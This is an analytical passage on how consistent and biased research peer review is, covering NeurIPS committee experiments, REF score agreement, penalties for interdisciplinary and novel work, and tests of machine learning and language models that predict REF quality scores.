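These studies compare individual reviewers, but a panel also discusses the work before it decides. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested the whole process by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the second, from 2021.

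| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers with different decisions | 26% | 23% |
| Different decisions expected by chance | 39% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |
| Kappa for the decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

A different committee would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but the committees remained about as consistent.

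The committees agreed least about the top papers. In 2021 they chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special recognition, and only 3 papers were on both lists. These choices also depended on how widely a paper would appeal, not only on its quality. Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers the reviewer considered the paper borderline, in 45% the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7% the reviewer thought the other committee was right. In some cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

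Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective, which implies a reliability of 0.50 for a single reviewer. That seems too high, because the averages of two independent groups of three reviewers would then correlate at about 0.75, and the committees' averages correlated at only 0.55. A correlation of 0.55 implies a reliability of about 0.29 per reviewer, close to the Norwegian results. The two estimates probably differ because reviewers of the same paper influence one another, so they agree with each other more than they would with outsiders.

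Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, had a similar problem when estimating how often two committees would disagree at ICLR, another machine learning conference. Public scores for 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025 gave an estimate of 20–25%, with no clear trend. But when Huang tested the method on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it predicted 22% disagreement on papers that had not been withdrawn, and the actual figure was 27%. Huang attributes part of the gap to discussions among reviewers.

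A broader data set points to a similar level of reliability. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and reports that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between two reviewers' scores.

Seven years after the first NeurIPS experiment, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with citations for all the papers they could trace. The correlation was 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 for the 680 rejected ones. They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Part of the difference arises because scores vary less among accepted papers than among rejected ones. If the correlation were 0.3 among all submissions, it would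 be about 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is lower than 0.15, but only by about two standard errors.

Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating consistency as a goal in itself. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly but choose badly. If reviewers are going to make mistakes, Cortes and Lawrence argue, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that the same kind of paper isn't always rejected.

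### The same article, scored twice in the REF

In REF 2021, two assessors first scored each output separately on a nine-point scale and then agreed on a score, as Thelwall and colleagues describe. The REF doesn't publish the two original scores, so they can't be used to measure reliability. In *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) instead compared provisional scores for the same article, since many articles were submitted by co-authors at different universities and received more than one.

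The table adds kappas to their figures. About 34% of all articles received 4*, 50% received 3*, 15% received 2* and 1% received 1*. The published figure for 2* is 5%, which must be a misprint because the shares would not add up to 100%. Two scores drawn at random from this distribution would match 39% of the time.

| Pair of scores | Same score | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Same article, same unit of assessment | 98.9% | 0.98 |
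| Same article, both in archaeology | 86.4% | 0.78 |
| Same article, different units | 58.9% | 0.33 |
| Same article, different units, projected to articles submitted only once | about 54% | 0.25 |
| Different articles from the same journal | 48.7% | 0.16 |

The 98.9% figure is too high to reflect independent scoring. In business and management, all 2,112 articles with multiple scores received the same score each time. Thelwall and colleagues think that assessors either copied the first score or checked for discrepancies. They therefore based their estimate of agreement within a unit on archaeology, the largest unit that did not seem to check its duplicates systematically.

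That estimate, usually rounded to 86%, rests on only 44 articles, and Thelwall and colleagues call it weak. Given sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 73% to 94%. If the archaeologists also compared some of their scores, agreement between independent scores would be lower.

Scores from different units are more likely to be independent, but the units may use different criteria. A medical panel and a sociology panel can reasonably disagree about the same article on public health. So 54% probably understates the agreement between two independent readings within one unit, and 86% may overstate it. The corresponding kappas, 0.25 and 0.78, are so far apart that we can't tell from them whether REF assessors are much more reliable than journal reviewers. Articles with several submissions also tend to be better than average. If a larger share of them received 4*, more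 of the agreement would be due to chance and the kappas would be lower.

Two units scoring the same article agreed 54% of the time, only slightly more often than assessors agreed on two different articles from the same journal (49%).

### How reviewer error limits the match with indicators

Reviewers' errors limit how closely any indicator can match their scores. Let X be an article's panel score and T the average score it would get from a very large number of similar assessors. Then X = T + e, where e is the panel's error. Similarly, let the indicator be Y = U + f, where U is its stable part and f is random error. The panel's reliability, R(X), is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, and the indicator's reliability, R(Y), is the variance of U divided by the variance of Y.

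If the errors are unrelated to each other and to T and U, they add to the variance of X and Y but not to their covariance. It follows that

observed correlation = true correlation × √[R(X) × R(Y)]

where the true correlation is the one between T and U. Even a perfect indicator, with a true correlation of 1 and no error of its own, could therefore reach only √0.34 = 0.58 if the reviewers' reliability were 0.34.

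Averaging the scores of several reviewers raises the ceiling. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k independent reviewers as kR / [1 + (k − 1)R], where R is the reliability of one reviewer. The table shows the results for both of Bornmann and colleagues' averages.

| Reviewers | Reliability, starting from 0.34 | Highest possible correlation | Reliability, starting from 0.23 | Highest possible correlation |
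|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

With two assessors per output, as in the REF, a reasonable guess is that reviewer error limits any indicator's correlation with panel scores to about 0.71. In chemistry, citations had a correlation of 0.57 with REF 2021 scores, which would rise to about 0.80 if the panel scores were free of error. But HEFCE's overall correlation of 0.28 for REF 2014 would rise only to 0.39. Reviewer error therefore can't explain most of the gap between citations and panel scores across the REF as a whole.

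In economics, a journal indicator correlated at 0.75 with REF 2014 scores, slightly above this ceiling. The economics panel may have been more reliable than the guess assumes, or its errors may not have been independent of the indicator's. If assessors overrate weak articles in famous journals, their errors will match those of the journal indicator, which then correlates with the panel's scores more strongly than a perfect measure of quality would.

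### Little time and unwritten rules

In REF 2021, more than 1,000 assessors each had about 370 outputs to score in roughly a year. At one hour per output, that is ten weeks of full-time work on top of their usual jobs. In LSE's *Time to abandon the gold standard* (2014), the historian Derek Sayer argued that the REF falls far short of international norms for peer review because it relies entirely on its own panels. On the LSE blog, Sayer also cited the physicist Peter Coles's estimate that each member of the physics panel for REF 2014 had to read 640 papers, or about two a day. Coles pointed out that nobody can referee papers at that rate as thoroughly as a journal would. However, REF assessors have an easier task than journal referees in one respect, because other reviewers have already checked most of the articles.

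Assessors also often have to score work outside their specialism. Thelwall and colleagues mention that the sub-panel covering library and information science had no expert on citation analysis. The sociologists Daniel Neyland and Sveta Milyaeva interviewed dozens of panel insiders, and Times Higher Education reports that some thought their panels' members were too old and that too few came from newer universities.

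Written criteria leave much for panels to settle among themselves. Michèle Lamont, a sociologist who studied American funding panels in the social sciences and humanities for *How Professors Think* (2009), found that members followed unwritten rules, such as deferring to colleagues on proposals in those colleagues' fields. This deference uses members' expertise, but a panel's agreed score may then be largely one person's opinion.

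In *The Evaluation Scale*, Derrick and Samuel (2016) interviewed evaluators for the UK's REF 2014 before they began assessing the impact of health research on society. Some intended to focus on the quality of the underlying research and others on its benefits to society. Derrick later asked in Fast Track Impact (2018) whether peer review was the right method for a criterion that so few people understood. Impact was a new criterion in 2014, and assessors had far more experience of judging articles, so they probably disagreed less about what to look for in an article.

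REF panels try to reduce differences between members' scores through calibration, in which members score the same examples and discuss the results before the main assessment. *The future of societal impact assessment using peer review* (2017) notes strong political reasons to want reviewers to agree, because agreement makes an assessment look efficient and fair. Calibration can teach assessors to apply the criteria properly, but it can also teach them a convention that another panel would not have adopted. Both would raise agreement within the panel, so higher agreement doesn't show which one happened.

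### Do assessors judge the journal instead of the article?

Assessors with little time to read may rely on the journal's name. In Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki's data from the Wellcome Trust, assessors' scores correlated more strongly with the journal's impact factor (0.48) than with each other (0.36). Adjusting for impact factor reduced the correlation between assessors to 0.15, and the correlation between scores and citations from 0.38 to 0.15. Much of the assessors' agreement could therefore be predicted from the journal.

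This could happen without any bias, if good journals publish good papers and assessors recognise them. To separate the two explanations, Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki compared papers with similar citation counts in a second data set, from a service in which experts recommend papers. Among papers with 90 to 110 citations, the share that experts rated "exceptional" was about ten times as large in journals with an impact factor above 20 as in journals with an impact factor below 10. They concluded that the journal had influenced the experts.

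The comparison assumes that papers with equal citations are equally good, but Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki themselves argue that citations are a very poor measure of merit. Papers in the leading journals may have been better in ways that citation counts missed, so some of the gap might remain even if the experts had ignored the journal. A cleaner test would have experts score the same papers with and without the journal's name.

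If assessors rely on the journal, that alone would produce some of the agreement between panels and indicators. Their scores would match a journal indicator because both use much the same information. They would also match citation counts better, because an article in a prestigious journal attracts more citations than it would elsewhere. The fall from 0.38 to 0.15 suggests how large this effect could be, although part of that fall probably reflects the journals' ability to select good papers.

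The REF data don't suggest that assessors simply copied journal rankings. Thelwall and colleagues found that no journal with more than 50 submitted articles had the same score for over 90% of them. Scores followed the journal most closely in economics, where two articles from the same journal had a 67% chance of receiving the same score.

Thelwall and colleagues also looked for words in titles, abstracts and keywords that were associated with high or low scores. The word "we" appeared in more than 72% of 4* articles but in fewer than 44% of those with 1* or 2*. Phrases such as "here we show" were also associated with high scores, probably because they are typical of prestigious journals' style. In medicine, terms from randomised trials were too. None of the terms they identified was a direct claim that the work was new or rigorous (*Terms in journal articles associating with high quality*,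 2022). These patterns don't prove that assessors responded to the wording, since better research may use different methods and appear in different journals.

### Do famous names and universities get higher scores?

REF assessors also know which university submitted an output, and usually who wrote it. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an experiment at WSDM 2017, a computer science conference, in which only some reviewers could see the authors' names. Those reviewers were significantly more favourable to famous authors and prestigious institutions than the reviewers who could not. Because both groups judged the same papers, the experiment is good evidence of bias, though among conference reviewers rather than REF assessors.

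The best-known evidence from the REF comes from Alan Dix, who served on the computing sub-panel in 2014 and later analysed its published results. In *Citations and Sub-Area Bias in the UK Research Assessment Process* (2015), he used the topic labels on computing outputs to compare panel scores with citations in each area. Theoretical areas scored much better than their citations predicted, and applied areas scored worse. Dix writes in *Value for money in research* that theoretical papers in the top 5% of their area worldwide by citations earned 4*, while papers on more applied and human-centred topics had to be in the top 0.5%.

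Dix then used citations to predict the results of whole institutions. Of the 27 that scored at least 25% below the prediction, 22 were post-1992 universities, many of them former polytechnics. Of the 18 that scored at least 25% above it, 17 were older universities. Dix suggests that the panel's treatment of applied research may explain this difference, because newer universities often do more applied work. The older universities' reputation could also have influenced the assessors.

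Some gap would appear even if neither explanation were true. Suppose research at older universities is on average one point better on some quality scale, and that differences in citations within each group come equally from quality and chance. If an older and a newer university have the same citation score, the older one has probably been a little unlucky and the newer one a little lucky. On average, the older one's research would still be half a point better, and a fair panel would give it a higher score.

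Dix went too far in *Evaluating research assessment* (2016) by suggesting that human processes "may be uniformly worse" than metrics. That conclusion holds only if citations are the correct standard, and citation habits may differ between logic and web research. Still, the tenfold difference between areas is large enough to need an explanation. At ICLR too, *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) found that papers with the same scores had different chances of acceptance depending on their subject. This suggests that the same score can mean different things in different parts of a field, though it doesn't show which topics deserved higher acceptance rates.

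### The case for panels

People who served on the REF 2014 panels have defended them. *Judging REF 2014 was 'inspiring and humbling'*, a letter in Times Higher Education, describes hundreds of academics carefully calibrating their judgments, and argues that one critic can't match their combined experience. There is little sign that discussion makes scores more repeatable, though it can correct mistakes, for example when one member notices a faulty proof. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. Hesselberg and colleagues also warn that members may converge because of group pressure or a senior colleague's authority.

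Panels are accountable in some ways. The REF chooses panel members after an open call for nominations, publishes their names and its criteria, and compares the distributions of scores across panels. However, it gives no reasons for individual scores, and Thelwall and colleagues found no sign that anyone had ever successfully challenged a result. A citation formula would be easier to check, but it would not necessarily be fairer.

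Panels can also judge things that citations don't measure. An expert can find a flaw before anyone has cited the paper, or recognise a study that changed medical practice but attracted few citations. Some of the disagreement between panels and indicators may therefore arise because the panels judged the work better. Disagreement between reviewers can be useful too, if each knows about different weaknesses.

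Panels also judge whole departments more reliably than single articles, because a department's score averages the scores of many outputs. If each output's score has a reliability of 0.51 and differences between departments make up a tenth of the variation in scores, the average score of 50 outputs has a reliability of about 0.92. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it leaves out any shared error, such as a bias against applied research.

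## Are interdisciplinary and new fields marked down?

Averaging over many outputs doesn't remove a bias against a whole kind of research. Critics have long suspected such a bias against interdisciplinary research, which combines ideas or methods from several disciplines, and against fields too new to have their own journals and reviewers. They claim that journal rankings place such work too low, that other researchers are slow to cite it, and that reviewers score it too harshly. The evidence differs for each claim.

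### Journal rankings

Many British business schools judge research by an Association of Business Schools list that grades journals from 1 to 4\*. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues, 2011) compared three leading business schools with three units in innovation studies, the study of how innovations arise and what they lead to. Business panels in national assessments often judge both kinds of unit.

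To measure how interdisciplinary each unit was, they sorted its publications into subject categories and calculated

diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the share of publications in category i, dᵢⱼ is the distance between categories i and j, based on citation patterns, and the sum covers all pairs in both orders. If a unit publishes half its work in management and half in ecology, and the distance between them is 0.9, it scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. With finance in place of ecology, at a distance of 0.2, it would score only 0.10. Rafols and colleagues also checked whether each unit's papers cited across distant fields, and whether its journals lay between the main disciplines. The innovation units were more interdisciplinary on all of these measures.

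| | Diversity of publications | Average grade on the journal list | Citations per paper | Field-normalised citations | Citations weighted by citing paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh (innovation) | 0.81 | 2.82 | 2.69 | 1.67 | 0.18 |
| Sussex (innovation) | 0.78 | 2.65 | 5.11 | 2.79 | 0.12 |
| Manchester (innovation) | 0.73 | 2.54 | 3.50 | 2.10 | 0.09 |
| Imperial (business) | 0.72 | 3.36 | 5.30 | 3.34 | 0.13 |
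| Warwick (business) | 0.68 | 3.01 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 0.07 |
| London Business School | 0.60 | 3.92 | 5.04 | 3.60 | 0.11 |

All three business schools rank above all three innovation units on the journal list. Sussex is level with the two best business schools on citations per paper. The last column divides each citation by the number of references in the citing paper, so a citation from a paper with 10 references counts five times as much as one from a paper with 50. This adjustment moves Edinburgh from last place to first.

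The orders differ partly because the 21 journals in the list's top class mostly cover management, business and finance. *Kybernetes* and other journals that welcome interdisciplinary papers tend to be graded low or left off the list, according to *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bathwater* (2015). Only 43% of Edinburgh's papers were in listed journals, compared with 93% of London Business School's. The averages in the table leave out unlisted papers, and counting those as zero would lower Edinburgh's average to 1.2 and London's to 3.6.

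Funding rules could widen the gap because they gave the top grades far more weight. Rafols and colleagues estimated that if panels graded papers by their journals, London's lead over Manchester would grow from about 50% on the journal list to 120% in funding.

The study shows that the list and the citation counts disagree, but it is weaker evidence that the list is wrong. It covers only six units, and the citation averages have standard errors of 8% to 18%. Imperial and London Business School also score higher than Sussex on field-normalised citations, though the difference is not statistically significant.

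The Australian Research Council graded more than 20,000 journals for Australia's first ERA round in 2010, giving A\* to roughly the top 5%, A to the next 15%, B to the next 30% and C to the rest. In May 2011 the research minister, Kim Carr, dropped the grades because research managers were setting targets for staff to publish in A\* and A journals. His decision is not evidence that the grades were biased against interdisciplinary work, but such targets would make any bias in a list more harmful, because researchers would have a reason to avoid the topics it undervalues.

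### Slow citations

Rafols and colleagues used citations to check a journal list, but citations can also undervalue unusual work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tracked 661,643 articles published in 2001 for 15 years. They counted an article as novel if its references included a pair of journals that no article since 1980 had cited together, and gave a higher score to pairs from more distant fields. Only 11% of articles had any such pair. They called an article "highly novel" if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

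A 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann illustrates the measure. It described a way to image brain tissue by shaving off thin slices inside an electron microscope. The paper cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs, and nine of these were new. Each new pair joined a materials science journal to a journal in neuroscience, cell biology or physiology. The method later helped researchers trying to map the brain's connections, but the paper was not among the 1% most cited in biology until 2012.

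This slow start was typical. When citations were counted over less than three years, highly novel articles were less likely than comparable articles to be among the 1% most cited. From the fourth year they were more likely to be, and after 15 years their odds were 57% higher, which would raise a 1% chance to about 1.6%. But their odds of being among the 10% least cited were also 15% higher.

Highly novel articles had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited by other fields, but no significant advantage in citations from their own field. A panel of specialists from the home field might therefore miss much of their influence.

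Highly novel articles also appeared in journals with impact factors 17% lower than those of comparable articles. Wang and colleagues suggest that leading journals resist novel work, but they knew only where articles were published, not which journals had rejected them. Researchers with novel work may have submitted it to lower-impact journals from the start. The novelty measure also counted a new pair of journals only if another article used it again within three years. This favours ideas that caught on, so Wang and colleagues also tested other versions of the measure.

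For the REF, the delay matters most for recent work. Articles published from 2026 onwards will have had less than three years to collect citations by the REF 2029 submission deadline in November 2028.

These results may not apply to interdisciplinary work. About 96% of the new journal pairs crossed disciplines, but fewer than 8% of the pairs that crossed disciplines were new, so most interdisciplinary work is not novel in this sense. Studies of interdisciplinary papers have reached conflicting conclusions about their citations. Liu and Rong (2026), in *Beyond citation-based metrics*, attribute the conflict mainly to measures based on the variety of a paper's references and to small samples from single disciplines.

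### Fields without a comparison group

Field normalisation depends on comparing a paper with others in its field. Rafols and colleagues give the example of science policy articles in medical journals. If a database classifies articles by journal, normalisation compares these articles with medical research, where citation habits are different.

A new field has this problem and others. Suppose 20 articles a year appear on a new topic, with an average of 4 citations, and one of them has 12. If the database files the topic under a large field with an average of 16, that article scores 0.75. If the topic had its own category, the article would score 3.0, but an average over 20 articles is unstable. If one of the other articles had 200 citations instead of 4, the average would rise to 13.8 and the first article's score would fall to 0.87.

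Growth can push scores in the other direction. Suppose every article cites five of the previous year's articles in its field. In a field of constant size, last year's articles then average five citations. In a field that doubles every year, they average ten, because twice as many articles are citing them. In a comparison of the two fields, the growing field's articles look twice as good because of growth alone. Weighting citations by the length of the citing paper's reference list doesn't correct for this.

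Even when a new field has a large and stable category, normalised citation scores can't show whether the field is worth funding, because normalisation sets every field's average to 1 regardless of how valuable its research is.

### Reviewers

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that grant evaluators were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise. They ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Because the assignment was random, the result can't be explained by specialists being given weaker proposals. It runs against grant reviewers' reputation for favouring their own discipline. Foss (2014), in *Evaluating New Ideas*, a blog post on the working paper, contrasts it with the folklore that economists routinely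 reject other disciplines' projects.

The experiment also measured novelty as the share of a proposal's pairs of medical subject terms that had never appeared together in earlier literature. Wang and colleagues report that evaluators gave highly novel proposals lower scores. Random assignment helps less here because novelty is a property of the proposal itself. Novel proposals may have received lower scores because they were less convincing or less likely to succeed. In a later review of experiments on peer review, in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) agrees with Cortes and Lawrence that reviewers are better at spotting weak work, and describes ranking at the frontier of knowledge as a distinct challenge.

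In the largest study of interdisciplinary proposals, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) analysed all 18,476 applications to one of the Australian Research Council's main grant programmes over five years. They measured how far apart the fields listed on each application were, and found that more interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to be funded. This remained true after they allowed for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution. They could not measure the quality of the proposals, so part of the result could still be because the more interdisciplinary ones were weaker.

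Journals treat finished papers somewhat differently. In *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025) studied 128,950 manuscripts, including rejected ones, submitted to 62 journals of a physics publisher between 2018 and 2022. They scored each manuscript twice with the same kind of diversity formula that Rafols and colleagues used, once on the topics in its title and abstract and once on the works it cited. The table shows how outcomes differed when each score was one standard deviation higher.

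| | Chance of acceptance | Chance of a positive review |
|---|---|---|
| More interdisciplinary topic | −1.2 percentage points | −0.4 percentage points |
| More interdisciplinary references | +0.9 percentage points | +0.7 percentage points |

The distinction between interdisciplinary topics and interdisciplinary references may explain some of the conflict between earlier studies. Xiang and colleagues point out that Bromham's team measured interdisciplinarity by the disciplines applicants declared, which are closer to a paper's topic, while studies that found benefits often measured it by references. Manuscripts with interdisciplinary topics did not do worse if their references were equally broad, possibly because reviewers from different disciplines each look for their own literature.

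All these effects are small. Journals accepted 54% of the manuscripts in the sample, and a topic two standard deviations more interdisciplinary than average would lower the chance of acceptance only to about 51%. The true penalty may be larger if journals rejected many interdisciplinary papers that never appeared elsewhere, because the sample excludes manuscripts that Xiang and colleagues could not find in a public database. Rejected papers made up 61% of all submissions but only 45% of the sample.

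The penalty also depends on who is judging. Journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary, or listed under several subjects, favoured both kinds of breadth. Xiang and colleagues also cite Seeber and others, who studied research proposals and found a smaller penalty when the reviewers did not sit on disciplinary panels.

### Interdisciplinary work in the REF

National assessments have produced little evidence of a penalty, although many academics believe there is one. In a survey about the UK's 1996 exercise, which Rafols and colleagues describe, 51% of researchers and 48% of panel members thought the exercise inhibited interdisciplinary research. The study nevertheless found no evidence of systematic discrimination.

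In *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) compared REF 2021 panel scores with citations for 73,612 articles from 2014 to 2017. Within each unit of assessment, they ranked the articles by citations and assigned star ratings in that order, giving each rating to as many articles as the panel had. They then checked whether articles flagged as interdisciplinary were rated higher or lower by citations than by the panel.

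Flagged articles gained in 20 of the 34 units when the ranking used the articles' own citations, and in 21 when it used their journals' citation rates. The chances of gains in at least that many units are 20% and 11%, so luck could easily explain the overall pattern. Thelwall and colleagues report probabilities of 0.081 and 0.054, which are the chances of exactly 20 and exactly 21 units. Only economics and law showed significant gains on both measures, based on 25 and 59 flagged articles.

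The flags are a bigger problem, because universities or panel members could add them, and universities differed in how often they did. If 60% of flagged articles and 20% of the others were truly interdisciplinary, the measured difference between flagged and unflagged articles would be only 40% of the real difference between interdisciplinary and other articles. Universities may also not have submitted interdisciplinary work that they expected to score badly, and the data can't show how that work would have scored.

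REF 2029 has dropped the flag for interdisciplinary work after feedback that it did not work. Universities no longer have to submit an article to the unit associated with its author's job, so they can look for the panel that suits it best. Submitting it to more than two units makes an audit more likely, and if the auditors decide that the article doesn't fit a unit, it counts as unclassified there. The choice of unit could matter a lot, because different units gave the same article the same score only about 54% of the time in 2021. A university can also ask a sub-panel to consider seeking advice from another.

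These rules make interdisciplinary work more likely to reach suitable readers. But without a flag, anyone testing for a penalty will have to identify such work from its text or references, as Xiang and colleagues did, and will need access to the confidential scores.

### Penalties that both methods share

The REF comparison measures only the gap between panels and citations. If both took half a star off every interdisciplinary article, the gap would be zero despite the penalty. Like a shared preference for famous universities, a shared penalty can even make the two methods agree more. For example, if quality and the random errors of a panel and an indicator each have a variance of 1, the panel and the indicator have a correlation of 0.50. If both also undervalue novel work, which adds a shared error with a variance of 0.5 unrelated to quality, their correlation rises to 1.5/2.5 = 0.60, but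 each one's correlation with quality falls from 0.71 to 0.63.

Novel work is the most likely to be marked down by both reviewers and citation indicators. Evaluators gave novel proposals lower scores, and both early citations and journal impact factors undervalued novel articles relative to their later citations. The evidence that reviewers penalize novelty is weaker for finished papers, since Xiang and colleagues cite research on 49 journals in which more novel submissions received better evaluations.

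It is less clear that peer review and citations both penalise interdisciplinary work. The business journal list ranked it low and grant reviewers funded it less often, but journal reviewers penalised it only slightly, and citations show no consistent penalty. Comparing peer review with citations can therefore reveal some of the bias, as it did for the journal list. New fields may be worse off, because panels consist mainly of people from established fields and normalised citation scores can be too high or too low. However, Boudreau, Wang and Xiang all studied individual proposals or papers, so their results don't show how reviewers treat a new field as a whole.

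Long-run citations can reveal a shared penalty in early judgments, as they did for the brain-imaging paper. But that check takes many years and works only for research whose value eventually shows up in citations.

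## Can machine learning and language models predict expert scores?

A citation indicator uses one or two facts about an article, while machine learning can combine hundreds. A language model can also process the text. The UK funding bodies commissioned a study, published in 2022, of whether such tools could reduce how much REF panels have to read.

### A thousand facts about each article

Thelwall and colleagues used the same 148,977 provisional REF 2021 scores as in their comparison with citations. They gave their programs about 1,000 features of each article, including its normalised citations, its journal's name and citation rate, its authors' track records, and words and short phrases from its title, abstract and keywords. In the main test, the programs learned from half of the articles from 2014 to 2018 in each unit of assessment and predicted the scores of the rest. The best programs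 combined many decision trees, which sort articles through a series of questions, such as whether an article has more than a certain number of citations.

In eight units, including clinical medicine, physics and economics, the best programs predicted the panel's grade correctly for roughly 65% to 72% of articles. A program that always predicted 3* would already be right about half the time, because panels gave that grade to about half of all articles. In the arts and humanities the programs did little better than guessing.

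The words in titles and abstracts seem to have helped mainly by revealing the style of prestigious journals. Adding the full text, where the team could find it, did not increase accuracy. Programs trained on articles from one year did worse on articles from other years, so a future panel would have to grade new articles to train them.

In the plan that would have saved the most work, panels would have read all the articles from the latest two years and half of the older ones, and a program would have graded the rest. In the eight most predictable units, this would have spared the panels from reading 12,639 articles. Institutions' predicted and actual average scores correlated at between 0.66 and 0.91. Their total scores correlated at 0.95 or higher, but totals also reflect an institution's size.

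Even so, some results would have changed a lot. On the articles that the program graded, small submissions could gain or lose up to 25%, and submissions with more than 250 outputs up to 6%. When the articles that people had graded were included, these changes fell to 8% and 2%. Thelwall and colleagues thought the changes "much too large to be acceptable". The predictions also tended to favour smaller and lower-scoring submissions, probably because a program with incomplete information predicts too many average grades, which helps weak departments and hurts strong ones.

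For large institutions in the most predictable units, though, the predictions distorted results less than having panels grade half of the outputs and double the totals, which is a simpler way to save work. The case against the programs is therefore weaker if panels would otherwise read fewer outputs.

The team also tried leaving only the easy cases to the program. Panels would first grade a tenth of the articles to train it. They would then grade the articles with the least certain predictions and retrain the program with those scores, in up to nine rounds. The program could then grade 3,688 articles with 85% accuracy, close to the weak estimate of 86% for agreement between assessors in the same unit. But this would save only the time of about 25 of the 1,000 assessors. Thelwall and colleagues advised against using predictions to help decide scores, and recommended pilot tests alongside the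 next exercise.

### How a language model scores an article

A language model learns patterns from a vast amount of text and can then write a reply to an instruction. Unlike the programs of 2022, it doesn't need a set of graded articles to begin with. The usual procedure appears in Thelwall (2025), in *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?*:

1. The researcher gives the model the REF's guidelines for assessors, slightly reworded, including the definitions of originality, significance, rigour and the star levels.
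2. The researcher adds the request "Score this:" and the article's title and abstract.
3. The model writes a report that includes a score. Each request runs in a separate session, so that one article's score can't affect another's.
4. The researcher repeats the request, usually five times, and averages the scores.
5. The researcher uses the averages to rank the articles within a field.

The models' rankings of articles are more useful than their scores because the models give most articles similar scores. Google's Gemma 3 27B, a model small enough to download, gave an average score of 2.66, compared with the REF average of 3.10. It gave no article in business, politics or sociology more than 3*.

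Averaging repeated scores helps to separate articles that would otherwise tie. If a model gives one article 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3, and another article 3 every time, the first ranks higher, with an average of 3.2 against 3.0. This works only if the scores vary. Gemma gave the same score all five times for 95.7% of articles, and averaging raised its correlations by 2% at most. Google's Gemini gave identical scores for only 45% of articles, and averaging raised its correlations by 8%.

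### What happens when department averages replace article scores

Because the article scores were deleted, later researchers mostly rely on department averages. If a department received 4* for 90% of its outputs and 3* for 10%, all its articles count as 3.9, although none of them received that score. Better articles come more often from departments with high averages, so a model that recognises good articles should still show a positive correlation between its scores and the department averages.

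Thelwall tested Gemma against this stand-in on 104,187 REF 2021 articles. Gemma's scores correlated positively with the stand-in in all 34 units, and the correlation was statistically significant in 30. The average correlation, weighted by the number of articles, was 0.239, compared with 0.252 for OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o-mini and 0.285 for the larger ChatGPT 4o. In most fields, the ChatGPT models matched the stand-in better than citations did.

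The stand-in usually makes correlations look too low. Suppose that a model's scores follow article grades in the same way within departments as between them, and let t be the share of the variation in article grades that lies between departments. Then

correlation with department averages = correlation with article grades × √t

The table works backwards from ChatGPT 4o's 0.285.

| Variation between departments (t) | √t | Implied correlation with article grades |
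|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.52 |

If departments account for only a tenth of the variation, the implied correlation is 0.90, which is hard to believe because errors in the panels' own scores probably keep any predictor's correlation below about 0.71. Either departments account for more of the variation, or ChatGPT's scores partly reflect something a department's articles share, such as their topics, writing style or expensive equipment. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* warns about this second possibility. The stand-in is therefore better for comparing models with one another than for estimating how accurately any of them scores articles, and even the comparisons can mislead if one model favours certain departments.

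### Smaller models, and models that reason

That study covered 13 models and 2,780 articles in six health and life science fields. Its first author, Thelwall, also scored every article himself so that the study would not rely on department averages alone. He had published in four of the six fields but was not an expert in any of them.

Both sets of scores led to similar conclusions. Models with around 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did about as well as the commercial ones, while a model with 1 billion was usually too small. Averaging five scores worked better than using a single score in all 16 comparisons. Adding four graded articles to the prompt as examples improved the match with department averages in nine of ten cases, but improved the match with Thelwall's scores in only six.

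Models that write out their reasoning before answering had no clear advantage, although they took five to ten times as long. An abstract may contain too little to reason about. If so, the result is weak evidence of how such models would do if given a whole paper, its data and its code.

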